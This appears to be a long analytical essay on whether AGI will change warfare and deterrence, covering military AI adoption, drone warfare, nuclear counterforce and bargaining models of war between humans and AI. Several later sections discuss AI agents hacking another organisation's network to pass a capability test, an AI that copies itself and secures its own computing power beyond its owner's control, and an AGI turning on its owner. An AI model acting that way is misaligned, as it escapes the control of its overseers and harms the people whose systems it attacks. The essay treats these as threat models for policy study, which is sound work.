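An army benefits from an invention only once it can buy it, staff it and fight with it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz divides the difficulty into two parts. Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs, which falls when civilian industry makes similar goods. Organisational capital is an institution's ability to change, which depends on how willing it is to experiment, how narrowly it defines its purpose and how long its habits have been established. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japn went further in building their navies around it.

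The theory suggests that many countries will be able to afford military AI, because companies pay to develop it for other customers, but that few will reorganise enough to get the most from it. An army that gives every headquarters an AI model but keeps its old procedures may just produce the same plans slightly faster.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay explains what such a reorganisation would have to supply. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, including the kind that fills in missing information, such as identifying an object in a photograph. This makes good data and sound judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Companies can often provide both. A ride-hailing firm, for example, has millions of past journeys to learn from, and everyone agrees on what counts as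 arriving.

War provides much less of either. Major wars are rare and differ from one another, so there is little representative data. Goals are vague, and the people fighting for them disagree. The enemy also has reason to corrupt the data or move the fighting into conditions the system wasn't trained on. Machine learning works best when its subject changes slowly, yet military AI is usually promoted as a way to make war change faster. Lindsay therefore expects more from AI in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis than in combat. He also expects armies that rely on AI to need more people to maintain it, correct it and argue about what it should do.

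His precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels in the 1980s because he thought the software could never be trustworthy. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions or know in advance what decoys the enemy would use. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but a nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

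Lindsay wrote this soon after ChatGPT appeared. He was describing systems that make narrow predictions, and he treated AGI as science fiction. A general system could handle some of the conditions he lists, such as the need for background knowledge and common sense, much better than those systems, though it still couldn't observe a war that hadn't happened. Even if humans kept making the judgements, as Lindsay expects, a commander could set the goals and leave nearly everything else to AGI, which would make the army very different from today's.

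Evidence from inside armed forces points towards slow adoption. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), on pairing American soldiers with AI, argues that progress in civilian AI probably won't transfer smoothly, because good small units depend on people who know one another extremely well. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI agents will require armed forces to replace a staff system about 200 years old with smaller headquarters. The companies selling the technology are more confident. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) compare the agents that their employer, Scale AI, is developing to a chess player who makes three moves for every one by the opponent. Cebrowski and Garstka made a similar promise about networks, and the results were disappointing. But those networks gave commanders more to look at, whereas the new agents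 are supposed to do some of the staff's work, so the earlier disappointment doesn't prove that agents will disappoint too.

### What a fixation on AGI might cost

Horowitz later applied this concern with adoption to AGI. In "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", a September 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he and Lauren Kahn argued that the United States was letting a speculative goal distort its policy. They fear that America will keep producing the most advanced models while other countries make better use of ordinary ones. China is also investing in AGI, but it puts more emphasis on adoption. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030.

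Horowitz and Kahn argue that a race to build AGI has no agreed finish line because AGI has no agreed definition. They also doubt that the winner could keep its advantage. Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but companies around the world profited from cars, and Ford led the early market because of how it made them. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports a similar argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread rather than on a single breakthrough.

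Horowitz and Kahn are concerned mostly with the work that the pursuit of AGI leaves undone. Officials need training, old data systems need replacing, and the Pentagon may have to spend billions of dollars on procurement. They cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent of AI pilot projects never reach production. These are rough figures about companies, and Horowitz and Kahn don't estimate how much adoption the pursuit of AGI has displaced. They also accept that investment in chips, research and electricity serves both AGI and adoption, so the two may compete less for money than for senior officials' time.

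The comparison with older technologies may also overstate the delay. Unlike electricity, AGI might help with its own adoption by cleaning up data or rewriting old software. It would be less able to overcome resistance within the military, such as a general's reluctance to give up half of his headquarters.

### A more demanding test

In *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), RAND asked whether AI would bring the next such upheaval. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, January 2026) assesses AI's effects on quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus dispersed command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues think the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates, above all by relying more on quantity.

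ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports the arithmetic. It comes from the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which

*fighting strength = individual quality × (number of units)²*

In the model, 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as an opposing drone, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A fleet of 950 cheap drones has a strength of 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win, and about 300 of them survive. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a ninefold advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, and the RAND team thinks that is probably about as large as a quality advantage gets against a capable opponent.

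Winning with greater numbers used to be expensive, but RAND estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so 950 of them would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. RAND's combat model overstates the advantage of large fleets because it lets every aircraft fire at any enemy throughout the battle and ignores range, fuel and bases. Even if it is only roughly right, air forces that have spent decades buying fewer, better aircraft have a serious problem.

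Burdette's team is closer to Weisiger on hiding and finding. AI will combine data from many sensors quickly, but it can also coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog reports that the team calls such systems "fog of war machines". Part of their reasoning is that combining sensor data is NP-hard, which means no known method guarantees a fast, exact answer in every case. This supports their view less than it seems to, because an army can often manage with an approximate answer. A stronger reason is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. The team also expects headquarters to keep setting objectives while local units decide how to meet them, since each knows things the other doesn't.

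Amos Fox's *Obstructive warfare* expects a cruder response. Armies that can't hide in the open may dig in or move into cities, where AI's speed is less useful. Others may attack the AI itself, and RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that such attacks could undermine strategic stability. Weisiger is probably right that enemies will respond to military AI, but their responses could be destabilising too.

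### Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars provide more evidence about drones than about AI. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described a visit to Ukraine in 2024. Most of the drones there had remote human pilots and were useless without a communications link. Jamming that link gave both armies a reason to let drones steer themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by lorry and attacked bombers at several air bases. Its security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. The AI's role was useful but narrow, and people had spent more than a year planning the operation.

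The 2026 war between the United States and Iran was a larger test. *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future", an Arabic translation of Scharre's 2026 essay) describes 39 days of fighting in which American forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including an E-3 early-warning plane from a fleet that now numbers 15. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its aims.

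That outcome fits Weisiger's view that military superiority doesn't guarantee political success. Scharre instead concludes that drones and AI are narrowing America's advantage, because weaker opponents can afford them, and that American forces must adapt. He is a former Pentagon official who wants to preserve that advantage, so he has reason to stress the danger, but the losses at American bases are hard to dismiss. However, those losses don't show how much difference AI made. By Scharre's own account, missiles destroyed the E-3 and hit five refuelling aircraft, and a country could have done that without AI.

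### Three claims that need separating

People who expect war to stay the same often don't distinguish between the claims that AGI won't come soon, that it will matter less than expected, and that its effects will be of a familiar kind. Lindsay makes all three claims, while Weisiger defends the second and third without taking a position on the first.

The claim about timing has held up worst. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn could describe the leading models as shallow reasoners that generalised poorly, but GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar environments make that description hard to defend a year later. These results don't prove that AGI is close, particularly on Lindsay's strict definition, but an estimate of almost no chance of AGI by 2041 now looks far too confident. A moderate delay wouldn't help defence planners much. Lawfare, which is sceptical of AGI by 2027, notes that even a date ten years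 later would be much earlier than surveyed AI researchers expect on average.

Weisiger's argument that AGI will matter less than expected is strong against anyone who expects instant, easy victory over a great power. AI progress in 2026 does little to weaken it, because a better model doesn't by itself build drones, retrain officers or govern a conquered city. But the argument assumes that opponents have time to respond, and no war has tested that against anything like AGI. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, say that AI has reached a tipping point and is finding new military and intelligence uses, so it is also becoming less safe to assume slow adoption.

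The third claim has held up best. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which drew on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises, found that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, though it leaves more room for error and miscalculation. But familiar effects can still be terrible. The machine guns and artillery of 1914 were not new in kind, and armies that knew about them in advance still suffered heavy losses.

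World politics could change even if warfare stays much the same. In the interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND says he expects significant discontinuities, though not everything we know will disappear overnight. One is a wider gap between the great powers and emerging ones, which lack the chips, money and energy to build the best AI. The cheap drones Scharre describes have the opposite effect, so a middling country could become both harder to attack and more dependent on the great powers.

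Anyone who has watched several promised revolutions fail may also dismiss the one that succeeds. Scharre gives the example of 1913, a decade after the first powered flight, when armies used aircraft mainly for reconnaissance. A sceptic who judged aircraft by that use would not have foreseen the bomber fleets that devastated cities thirty years later. Lindsay comes close to this mistake when he jokes that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Although the failures of the 1990s are good evidence that enthusiasts underestimate friction and clever enemies, they are poor evidence about what AI can do, since the networks of that decade could carry information to a commander but couldn't act on it.

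Horowitz and Kahn mostly avoid the mistake. They wrote with Laura Resnick Samotin in *A Force for the Future* (2022) that AI could redefine military strength, so they object to the pursuit of AGI and not to AI itself. Weisiger's argument would be much weaker if one side's AI kept its advantage through a long campaign against a capable enemy that was trying hard to counter it. That has not happened so far in Ukraine or Iran.

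## The case for new strategic theory

The armies that Weisiger and Biddle describe can keep learning from each other because people run them, and people can usually work out what other people are trying to do. Strategists who want new theory expect AGI to remove this mutual understanding. An American military theorist, researchers at a nuclear weapons laboratory and the Chinese army's newspaper have all made this case, but they disagree considerably about how much of the old theory needs replacing.

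### What the critics would discard

Ben Zweibelson would discard the most existing theory. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, noted that people invented every existing theory of war, and argued that an AI much cleverer than people might invent others, which its supposed commanders couldn't follow. He took the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single decision-maker in charge of a whole civilisation. In 2023 he thought an AI that clever was decades if not centuries away, but Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AGI within about a decade. By AGI he means an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in every relevant field, which many other writers would call superintelligence.

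Zweibelson mainly criticizes the tradition of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who saw war as a tool states use for political ends. Western doctrine still looks for a decisive result, in which one side defeats the other's army and breaks its will to resist. Zweibelson doubts that this approach will remain valid once a weapon can have purposes of its own. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which does only what its makers designed it to do, an AGI could change its aims and turn on its owner.

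He also thinks an AGI could win without defeating an army. In what he calls "phantasmal war", it would attack a society's ability to tell what is real, using untraceable cyberattacks, financial collapse and convincing forgeries at the same time, until soldiers saw no reason to leave their barracks. In one of his fictional examples, almost overnight, 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist unification with China. The rest rarely use computers or avoid certain social media.

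Zweibelson proposes replacing Clausewitz's theory with "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is the study of last things, and Zweibelson builds on Anatol Rapoport, who described religious and Marxist philosophies of war that expect a final battle. The struggle over AGI might be the last war, because afterwards humans might no longer be able to fight one. This would matter to strategists because the loser could not learn from defeat and try again, as states could in Clausewitz's theory.

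His recommendations are much less radical. He wants export controls on chips, sanctions, better protection against theft, critical infrastructure located in the United States, and a lead of one or two years over China. A strategist could propose the same list without any knowledge of techno-eschatology. He even fits phantasmal war into Sun Tzu's teaching, more than two thousand years old, that war is deception.

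The Los Alamos researchers would keep far more. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, which three of them wrote in November 2025, criticises the current American defence programme for assuming that science advances slowly enough for planners to keep up. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Meanwhile, AI has advanced some research much faster than past trends suggested. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years.

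The researchers picked that example after the fact, from a field with plentiful data and a clear measure of success. Lindsay's point that war provides little of either applies here too. Their argument about costs is more general. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea for breaking codes in a year, for about a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, so they may be worth running even if nearly every attempt fails. This works only where checking an answer is cheap, as it is in code-breaking. A new way of finding submarines, which the researchers also mention, would need trials at sea.

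They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories, which would search for new threats before rivals found them. They would keep the nuclear deterrent and add a wide, constantly changing range of other ways to retaliate, though they admit that this could start an arms race. To prepare for AI outside human control, they want an isolated machine for studying it, dedicated response teams and more secrecy about detection methods, which developers now feed to their models as training data. Los Alamos would benefit from much of this spending. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they know of no AI breakthrough that has yet undermined American military superiority.

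Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, question more of existing strategy than Los Alamos does but keep more of it than Zweibelson. Hu designed the Chinese army's first large computer wargaming system. In a January 2025 essay for the army newspaper, *PLA Daily*, they rejected the idea that AGI would merely make existing weapons smarter. They conceded that cyber weapons had disappointed early enthusiasts, but thought AGI was different because it would speed up science. They weren't sure it would make a good deterrent, because a government would lose much of the deterrent effect unless it let AGI decide when to fire, which would leave life-and-death decisions to a machine.

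They nevertheless kept Clausewitz's core idea, writing that the form of war might change but that it would still mean forcing an enemy to submit. They advised studying AGI, keeping it under human control and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI, but they did not offer a new theory. One essay is not Chinese policy, although the newspaper's editors check that articles suit the army and the party.

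### Companies that own the decisive capability

The best reason to want new theory is that AGI could give decisive power to actors unlike states. States mostly practise deterrence on each other. A state has territory, leaders and a great deal to lose, and it can normally control its weapons. An actor empowered by AGI might lack some of these features.

AI companies are the most familiar of them. Zweibelson observes that states used to control all the major weapons, whereas private industry is now in the lead. A company might therefore discover that it has a decisive capability before its government does. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, proposes separate categories for the AGI that companies sell and the AGI that states build for intelligence and war. Max thinks the usual term for technology with both civilian and military applications, "dual-use", hides how differently the two kinds develop.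 Discoveries pass easily from companies to armies through hiring, copying and espionage, but habits of cooperation don't. Engineers in rival countries might therefore agree on safety standards while their governments keep military projects secret. The categories are hardest to apply to a model that a company sells to both the public and the army.

States have dealt with overly powerful companies before, though slowly. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858, after a major rebellion. An AI company has no army, and a government can reach its staff, data centres and bank accounts. A foreign rival would presumably threaten that government and expect it to restrain the company. Deterrence could work this way, but only if officials knew what the company was doing.

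The laws of war may need more work. The Los Alamos researchers ask whether AI companies and their scientists would become lawful targets if an army relied on their models to fight. Existing law protects civilians and allows attacks on military objectives, which makes it hard to apply to a data centre that serves both hospitals and a bombing campaign.

### Individuals with weapons of mass destruction

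In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon firmly defends nuclear deterrence but warns about the people it does not deter. He thinks the main danger from AGI comes from individuals and small groups, not from war between great powers. They could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run mass subversion campaigns that weaken social bonds. The subversion he fears resembles Zweibelson's phantasmal war, but he doesn't think it requires anyone to abandon what they know about nuclear weapons.

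Retaliation deters governments partly because they have cities to lose, but someone planning a massacre may expect to die anyway. Dumbacher also accepts that language models can spread once-protected information about how to build such weapons. How much this matters depends on whether instructions are enough to build one, which researchers can test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only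 the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

The AI didn't help people finish the three core tasks, as four of those who had it (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those without it. It may have helped them get further. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most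 helpful resource.

This is good evidence that a chatbot couldn't turn an average student into a virologist in 2025, but much weaker evidence about AGI. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, and AI has improved considerably since. Models that gave correct sequences would remove one of the obstacles the volunteers faced, though they wouldn't supply practical skill. Unlike the volunteers, a terrorist would have to find or build a laboratory in secret, but might have several years and some training.

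Governments can rely more on denial and less on punishment. The Los Alamos researchers discuss stockpiling countermeasures for rapid use, building safeguards into models and strengthening efforts to stop people from acquiring weapons, but none of these satisfies them. Safeguards break easily, openly available models are not far behind the best ones, and governments dislike paying in advance for threats that may never appear. Still, the problem is more a shortage of good policy than of theory. Strategists have understood denial for decades, but it is difficult to do well enough against so many possible attackers.

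### Agents that nobody ordered to attack

Transluce's finding about American government websites suggests that AI agents can cause trouble without being ordered to. In a more serious case, a company could be testing how well its agents can hack, and the agents might break into another organisation's network to pass the test, although neither the company nor any government had told them to.

If the developer were American and the victim were a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the United States was attacking China, perhaps before the developer knew its agents were involved.

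Tracing the attack to the developer would not show whether anyone had intended it. Investigators often infer an attacker's purpose from what it stood to gain, but the purpose here might make sense only to someone who knew about the test. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway experiment, and the victim might be unable to tell whether that was true. The Los Alamos researchers worry about a different problem, that AI will produce weapons that are hard to trace, or disinformation about who used them.

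Threatening the agents themselves would make little sense, because they would have no country and perhaps nothing to lose. Threatening the people who run them is more promising. A company that faces heavy fines or a ban on further training has a reason to spend more on containment. Such threats deter carelessness rather than aggression, and governments can make them through ordinary domestic law.

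Responsibility between states is harder to assign. International law generally holds a government responsible for private conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, though it must also not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. After an accident like this, Washington could truthfully say that it had neither ordered the attack nor known about it. States could instead agree that each government must pay for serious damage by any AI that companies run on its soil, whatever anyone intended. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a precedent. It requires a state that launches an object into space, or lets someone else launch from its territory, to pay for the damage if the object falls on another country, even if nobody was at fault. A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong reason to inspect their companies, and they would gain much less by blaming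 a runaway experiment. The rule would have to provide for compensation rather than retaliation, because retaliation could turn an accident into a war.

None of this would help with an AI that its owner could no longer stop. The Los Alamos researchers treat such a system as a new kind of enemy. They doubt that threats would work on a powerful AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power.

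### Bargaining with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein is less ready to abandon existing theory. He uses Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war, replacing one of the states with an AI or a group of AIs. For the model to apply, the AI must have goals that conflict with humanity's, be able to anticipate an opponent's decisions, and have roughly as much power as humanity, but it doesn't need a government.

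In the model, two sides divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, one side wins everything with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d*. The expected values of fighting are

*p(1 − d)* for one side and *(1 − p)(1 − d)* for the other.

The two sides' expected payoffs from war add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of the resources that war would destroy. Because this is less than the whole, some peaceful division must be better for both. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, and both would prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40. The calculation does not depend on either side being human.

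The same model can explain why they might fight anyway. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from a war, and a total of 1 can't be split to give both that much. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about the odds. Scores on AI tests are a poor guide to who would win, there is no record of wars between them, and people may assume that AI will always be docile.

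An AI that keeps improving creates a different problem, because humans may do better by fighting before it grows stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides must divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year, and that a war now would decide both divisions and destroy a fifth of each. If humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now, their expected gain from fighting is 144. If their chance will fall to 10 per cent by next year, the AI will then have to offer them only 8 to keep the peace. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get only 108 in total. The AI could promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise. Bargaining is more likely to keep the peace when power changes gradually, so Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems.

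He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often stop at boundaries both can recognise, such as a river, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons, and that this often depends on each side being able to retaliate in kind. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's remedies include a clear separation between civilian and military AI, property rights that would let AIs trade with people, and a territory of their own, possibly Antarctica.

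Goldstein makes a good case that existing theory is still useful when an actor isn't a state. He uses it to explain what would make a war more likely and what people could do about it. His model also narrows the disagreement with Los Alamos, because an AI that needs chips and electricity has something to lose. A threat to cut them off might influence the AI if it acted fairly rationally, as the model assumes.

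But the model covers only part of the problem. Goldstein excludes AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity, because it would have no reason to negotiate with humans, so the model leaves out Zweibelson's singleton. Agents that run out of control during a test could also fall outside its range, because they might make no demands, hold no territory or wealth, and form no lasting group that could keep an agreement. Better containment would do more to prevent such accidents than any bargain.

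### Is there a rival theory?

A replacement for deterrence theory would have to identify the actors, explain what drives them and predict how they will respond to each other, in a form that events could contradict. Zweibelson comes closest to offering something this ambitious, but his ideas are also the hardest to test. He predicts that virtually everything people now understand about modern warfare will be irrelevant in the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s, which gives a government little to check before then. And if the losers of a phantasmal war may never notice that they have lost, a government that saw no sign of war could not tell whether it was at peace or had been defeated.

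His story about Taiwan is easier to test than the theory it illustrates, because pollsters could detect a sudden change in a country's public opinion that occurred only among users of particular platforms. A government that took the danger seriously could start collecting the polling data now.

The Los Alamos paper contains claims that people could check sooner. If large numbers of AI agents found cheap ways to defeat weapons that will stay in service for decades, the case for changing the defence programme would be strong. If the agents repeatedly failed, the case would be weaker, though a rival might still have found something the Americans had missed. These results would test the programme's assumptions rather than a new theory. The researchers' model for the change they want is the early nuclear age, with its mixture of prevention, deterrence and defence.

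So far, the critics have listed ways existing theory could fail, and these call for different remedies. Dealing with powerful companies and dangerous individuals mostly requires better policy, while accidents caused by runaway agents require engineering and liability rules. The case for new theory is strongest for an AI that is far more powerful than people and that nobody controls. Nobody has a tested theory for that situation, and the only sound strategy may be to avoid building such an AI.

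## Could AGI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Even if people kept every AGI under control, deterrence theory could fail if one nuclear power used AGI to disarm another or to shield itself from the other's retaliation. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to invade

In the 1960s Thomas Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon considers this more important than the size of the explosions. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on how its forces compared with the invader's, and therefore, in the long run, on its population, economy and allies. A country that can destroy the invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield doesn't need to match the invader in any of these.

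Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of the United States' and 2 per cent the size of China's. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons make it quite secure. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop its nuclear programme.

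Fearon compares intense great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake can outbid a much stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would to remove him. So a country might use AGI to double its economy and build the world's best drones, and still find a nuclear-armed rival too dangerous to invade.

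*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Even if deterrence held, a country that lost the AGI race might keep its own territory safe but lose most of its influence abroad.

North Korea is an imperfect test of Fearon's argument. The regime survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China's support and conventional weapons that threatened Seoul. It also has one of the smallest nuclear arsenals, so it could be among the first to lose its deterrent if AGI made weapons easier to find. Larger and more varied arsenals are a better guide to whether AGI could end mutual vulnerability. Fearon says AGI could do that only by enabling either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect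 defence.

### Limits on imaginary powers

People can defeat any argument about deterrence if they can assume AGI has whatever abilities they imagine. Fearon calls this style of debate "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could hack a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could disconnect that system from outside networks. If AGI then brainwashed the officers who ran the system, Fearon admits he has no answer, though he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. If AGI perfected missile defence, the rival could smuggle bombs in instead.

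He therefore looks for things that no AGI could do. An AGI couldn't break the laws of physics. It couldn't predict a coin toss without information it has no way of getting, so Weisiger's point about random choices holds here too. It also couldn't reliably predict single events that depend on huge numbers of interactions, such as whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead. And even a brilliant weapon design would face the obstacles to adoption that Horowitz describes.

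*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon (RAND, 2025), takes a similar approach. It looks for limits in physics and in computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder to solve as they grow. Such limits, like the speed of light, are a good reply to the claim that AGI could do anything. They are less helpful for judging whether AGI could find submarines, because physics doesn't rule out detecting a large steel object in the sea.

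### Finding submarines and launchers

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons "counterforce". To disarm a large nuclear power, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and silos at almost the same time. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the difficulties in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026.

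Submarines at sea are generally the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean around them. They are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and radar satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Underwater drones could then search the most promising areas.

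*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that large constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines across whole oceans, and that improved drones could keep following them. It estimates that the lasers could reach 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. This looks optimistic, since the lasers used to map the seabed from aircraft usually reach only a few tens of metres down.

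The country that owns the submarines would also respond. It could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it could attack the drones hunting them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States and Russia could move missile submarines to Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. Tom Stefanick, whose analysis Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

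Mobile launchers are large lorries that carry many of Russia's and China's missiles. Crews hide them under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to looking for them, because the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and China's military parades provide images of launchers for training. An attacker wouldn't need a launcher's exact location, because it could bombard the surrounding area.

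The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on how long they take to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher able to drive in any direction at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of 1,960 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecked every launcher within 3 kilometres, covering that area would take about 70 warheads. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in 10 minutes, which would cut the number to about 8, but doubling the launcher's speed would raise it again to about 31. Real roads would limit where a launcher could go, but every convincing decoy would give the attacker another area to bombard. This is why Winter-Levy says that simple measures such as faster lorries can make a first strike much harder.

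### Can any computer solve the search?

Geist (2023) makes a stronger claim than Fearon. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, a book on AI and nuclear war, he argues that even a very powerful computer can't be counted on to lift the fog of war. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains two reasons why.

The first is that the data may be wrong. Sensors fail, and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy is deceiving them, but can't get that theory from the reports alone because they may be part of the deception. Geist said in an interview carried by KBIA (2023) that a bigger computer doesn't provide knowledge you lack.

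The other reason is computational complexity. Suppose two satellites each report 300 vehicles, and a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. If it can score how well each pair matches, it can find the best overall matching quickly. A third satellite adds useful information, but it makes the general problem NP-hard, the same difficulty that Burdette and colleagues, including Geist, saw in conventional war.

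An approximate answer is less useful in a disarming strike than in an ordinary battle, because one that is 98 per cent right may still leave the enemy with enough weapons to destroy several cities.

Geist gives good reasons to doubt anyone who guarantees that AGI would find every weapon, but he hasn't shown that it would always miss at least one. Lin points out that the mathematical result concerns the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. Approximate methods can also come very close to the best answer when their assumptions are right. The defender would try to make those assumptions wrong, and has an advantage because it can test decoys against its own weapons and simulated attacks. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist, and that caution seems right.

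### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has 100 targets and destroys each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

At least one target would therefore survive almost two times in three. With 300 targets, a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything requires a success rate per target of

*0.95^(1/300) ≈ 0.9998*

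which allows about one failure in 6,000 attempts. The number of targets is also likely to grow. Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a US Defense Department report that expects China to match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. And one survivor can matter enormously, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

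An attacker could improve its odds by firing several warheads at each target. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and warheads fail independently, all four warheads fired at a silo would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The attacker would then have a 97 per cent chance of destroying all 300 silos. So the requirement is difficult but not absurd for targets in known positions.

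Many failures would not be independent, though. If four warheads were aimed at the wrong valley, all four would miss. If the AI mistook a new type of decoy for the real launchers, it might misdirect the whole attack. If the chance of such a shared error were 10 per cent, the attacker's chance of complete success could never exceed 90 per cent, however good its missiles were. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the odds reliably, because nobody can rehearse the attack against the real enemy.

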